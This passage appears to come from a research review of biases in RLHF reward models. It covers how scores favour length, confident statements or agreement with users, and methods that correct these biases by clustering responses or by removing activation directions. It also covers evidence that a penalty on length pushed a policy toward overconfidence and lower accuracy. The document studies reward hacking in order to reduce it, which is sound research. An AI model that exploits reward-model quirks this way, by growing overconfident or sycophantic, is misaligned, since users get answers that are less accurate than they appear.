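Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters. In their model with two equally common classes of response and uniform deviations, the difference between good and bad responses contributes a variance of s²/4, and deviations unrelated to quality contribute s²/12. Perfect clustering would remove only the variance unrelated to quality, leaving three quarters of the total. The theorem also applies less strongly to the algorithm they used, GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking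 of a group's scores. Razin and colleagues' main experiments used an algorithm without this division.

The objection is stronger for differences that clustering removes altogether. If one of eight fluent answers has a wrong date and the reward model scores it only slightly lower, clustering will probably put all eight together, and the policy will learn nothing about the date. Dropout measures only how much the score varies when parts of the network are missing, so it can't separate a small score gap caused by a mannerism from one caused by an error that most raters missed. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may slow learning and so limit how good the policy becomes.

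### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal numbers instead of its training data or its final scores. To find the direction that represents length, they run the reward model on padded and concise correct solutions to the same problems. They collect the list of numbers h that reaches the last layer for each solution, average the lists for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length one gives a direction p. When the model scores a new response, they replace h with

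h − α(p·h)p

where α sets the strength of the correction. The last layer multiplies h by its weights w, so the score falls by α(p·h)(w·p), which is how much of the direction the response contains times how much the last layer rewards it. For example, if w·p is 0.5, and p·h is 6 for a long response and 2 for a short one, the direction gives the long response a lead of 2. Setting α to 1 removes this lead, 0.5 halves it, and 1.5 turns it into a deficit of 1.

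The correction requires no retraining. A developer could adjust α, which controls how much credit is removed along that direction, to try to leave as much as raters' choices support. Fein and colleagues almost always set α to 1, which removes all of the credit.

The correction removed most of the old DeBERTa model's preference for long responses, reducing the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced the newer models' excessive penalty on length. When Fein and colleagues had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

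One correction for the bias against hedging used the difference between "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and a plain statement. Before the correction, the newer models preferred plain answers almost regardless of whether they could answer the question. Afterwards, each model preferred plain answers on questions it got right and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. This is a good result because the correction seems to have revealed information about the model's own reliability that the bias had obscured.

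The strength matters more when answers state a level of confidence. This table gives the correlation between the confidence level that each reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer:

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
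| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Correction at full strength at least doubled the correlation for both Skywork-Qwen models but removed most of it for the two Llama models. The direction evidently encoded both an unjustified preference for confident statements and some real information about when confidence was justified. A developer would need questions with known answers to find the right strength for each model.

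Fein and colleagues could not correct sycophancy with this method, because every reduction in agreement with users' wrong guesses also reduced agreement with right ones or had some other side effect. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when they combined the corrections for length, hedging and position. They could confirm statistically only that the drop was less than five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

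### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one feature can change the policy's use of others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each version four times. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the policy changed as follows:

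| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The length penalty shortened responses by a sixth, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate. Confidence and accuracy did not change in training without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

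Suppose a caveat makes a reward model subtract 0.3 for hedging and add 0.3 for the extra length. The two biases cancel, so training doesn't change how often caveats appear. If a developer removes the length bonus, the −0.3 remains. At λ = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of a caveat by e^(−3), so a policy that put caveats in half its responses would put them in 5%. Fein and colleagues found that reward models do tend to penalise hedging. A direct penalty on tokens discourages caveats even more.

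The experiment doesn't establish that this happened. Shorter answers may have left out steps or facts that the policy needed to get open questions right, in which case accuracy would have fallen even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. Penalties of 4 and 8 points are also large, and a smaller one might have done less harm. Lamparth and colleagues had reason to expect sycophancy to change too. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. But the length penalty didn't significantly change sycophancy.

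### Why a fixed test set misses this

Developers usually check a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses such as RewardBench 2. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or makes the policy worse, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and audit set but different starting models. After training, one policy improves without picking up a new bias, one improves but picks up a new bias, one picks up a new bias without improving, and one gets worse.

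The caveat example helps explain the proof. Removing the credit for length makes the first model lose nearly all of its caveats, but it would hardly affect a second starting model that almost never writes them. The reward model gives every response in the audit set the same score in both cases. The outcome depends on π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ), and an audit set of other models' responses contains no information about π₀. Responses from the starting model would help, but even a large sample may contain few examples of a rare habit that training will make common.

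A correction can also reduce a measured bias across prompts but worsen it among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the average correlation between score and length fell in magnitude from 0.32 to 0.04. But some prompts call for longer answers than others, and a policy's responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. When the corrected models selected the best of several answers, results improved in some settings and worsened in others, and one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points. Fein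 and colleagues' method did better in the same tests, improving results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing the outputs of two policies, one trained with the correction and one without. If quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes, the correction has worked. The comparison also directly shows any rise in stated confidence or in factual errors. They prove that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome, though this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They suggest using best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two unrelated starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

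Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting reward model biases reported enough to rule out a shift of the bias to another feature. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, in some cases only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Another 12 measured an improvement in the policy's outputs but didn't track other features the correction might have changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality at all.

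A comparison of policies still covers only the features that somebody decides to measure. Lamparth and colleagues accept that passing this comparison rules out substitution only among those features. An automated search like that of Wang and colleagues could add to these features if it looked for differences between the corrected and uncorrected policies' responses. Raters could then read twenty responses from each policy side by side, which might let them notice a habit that no single pair reveals.
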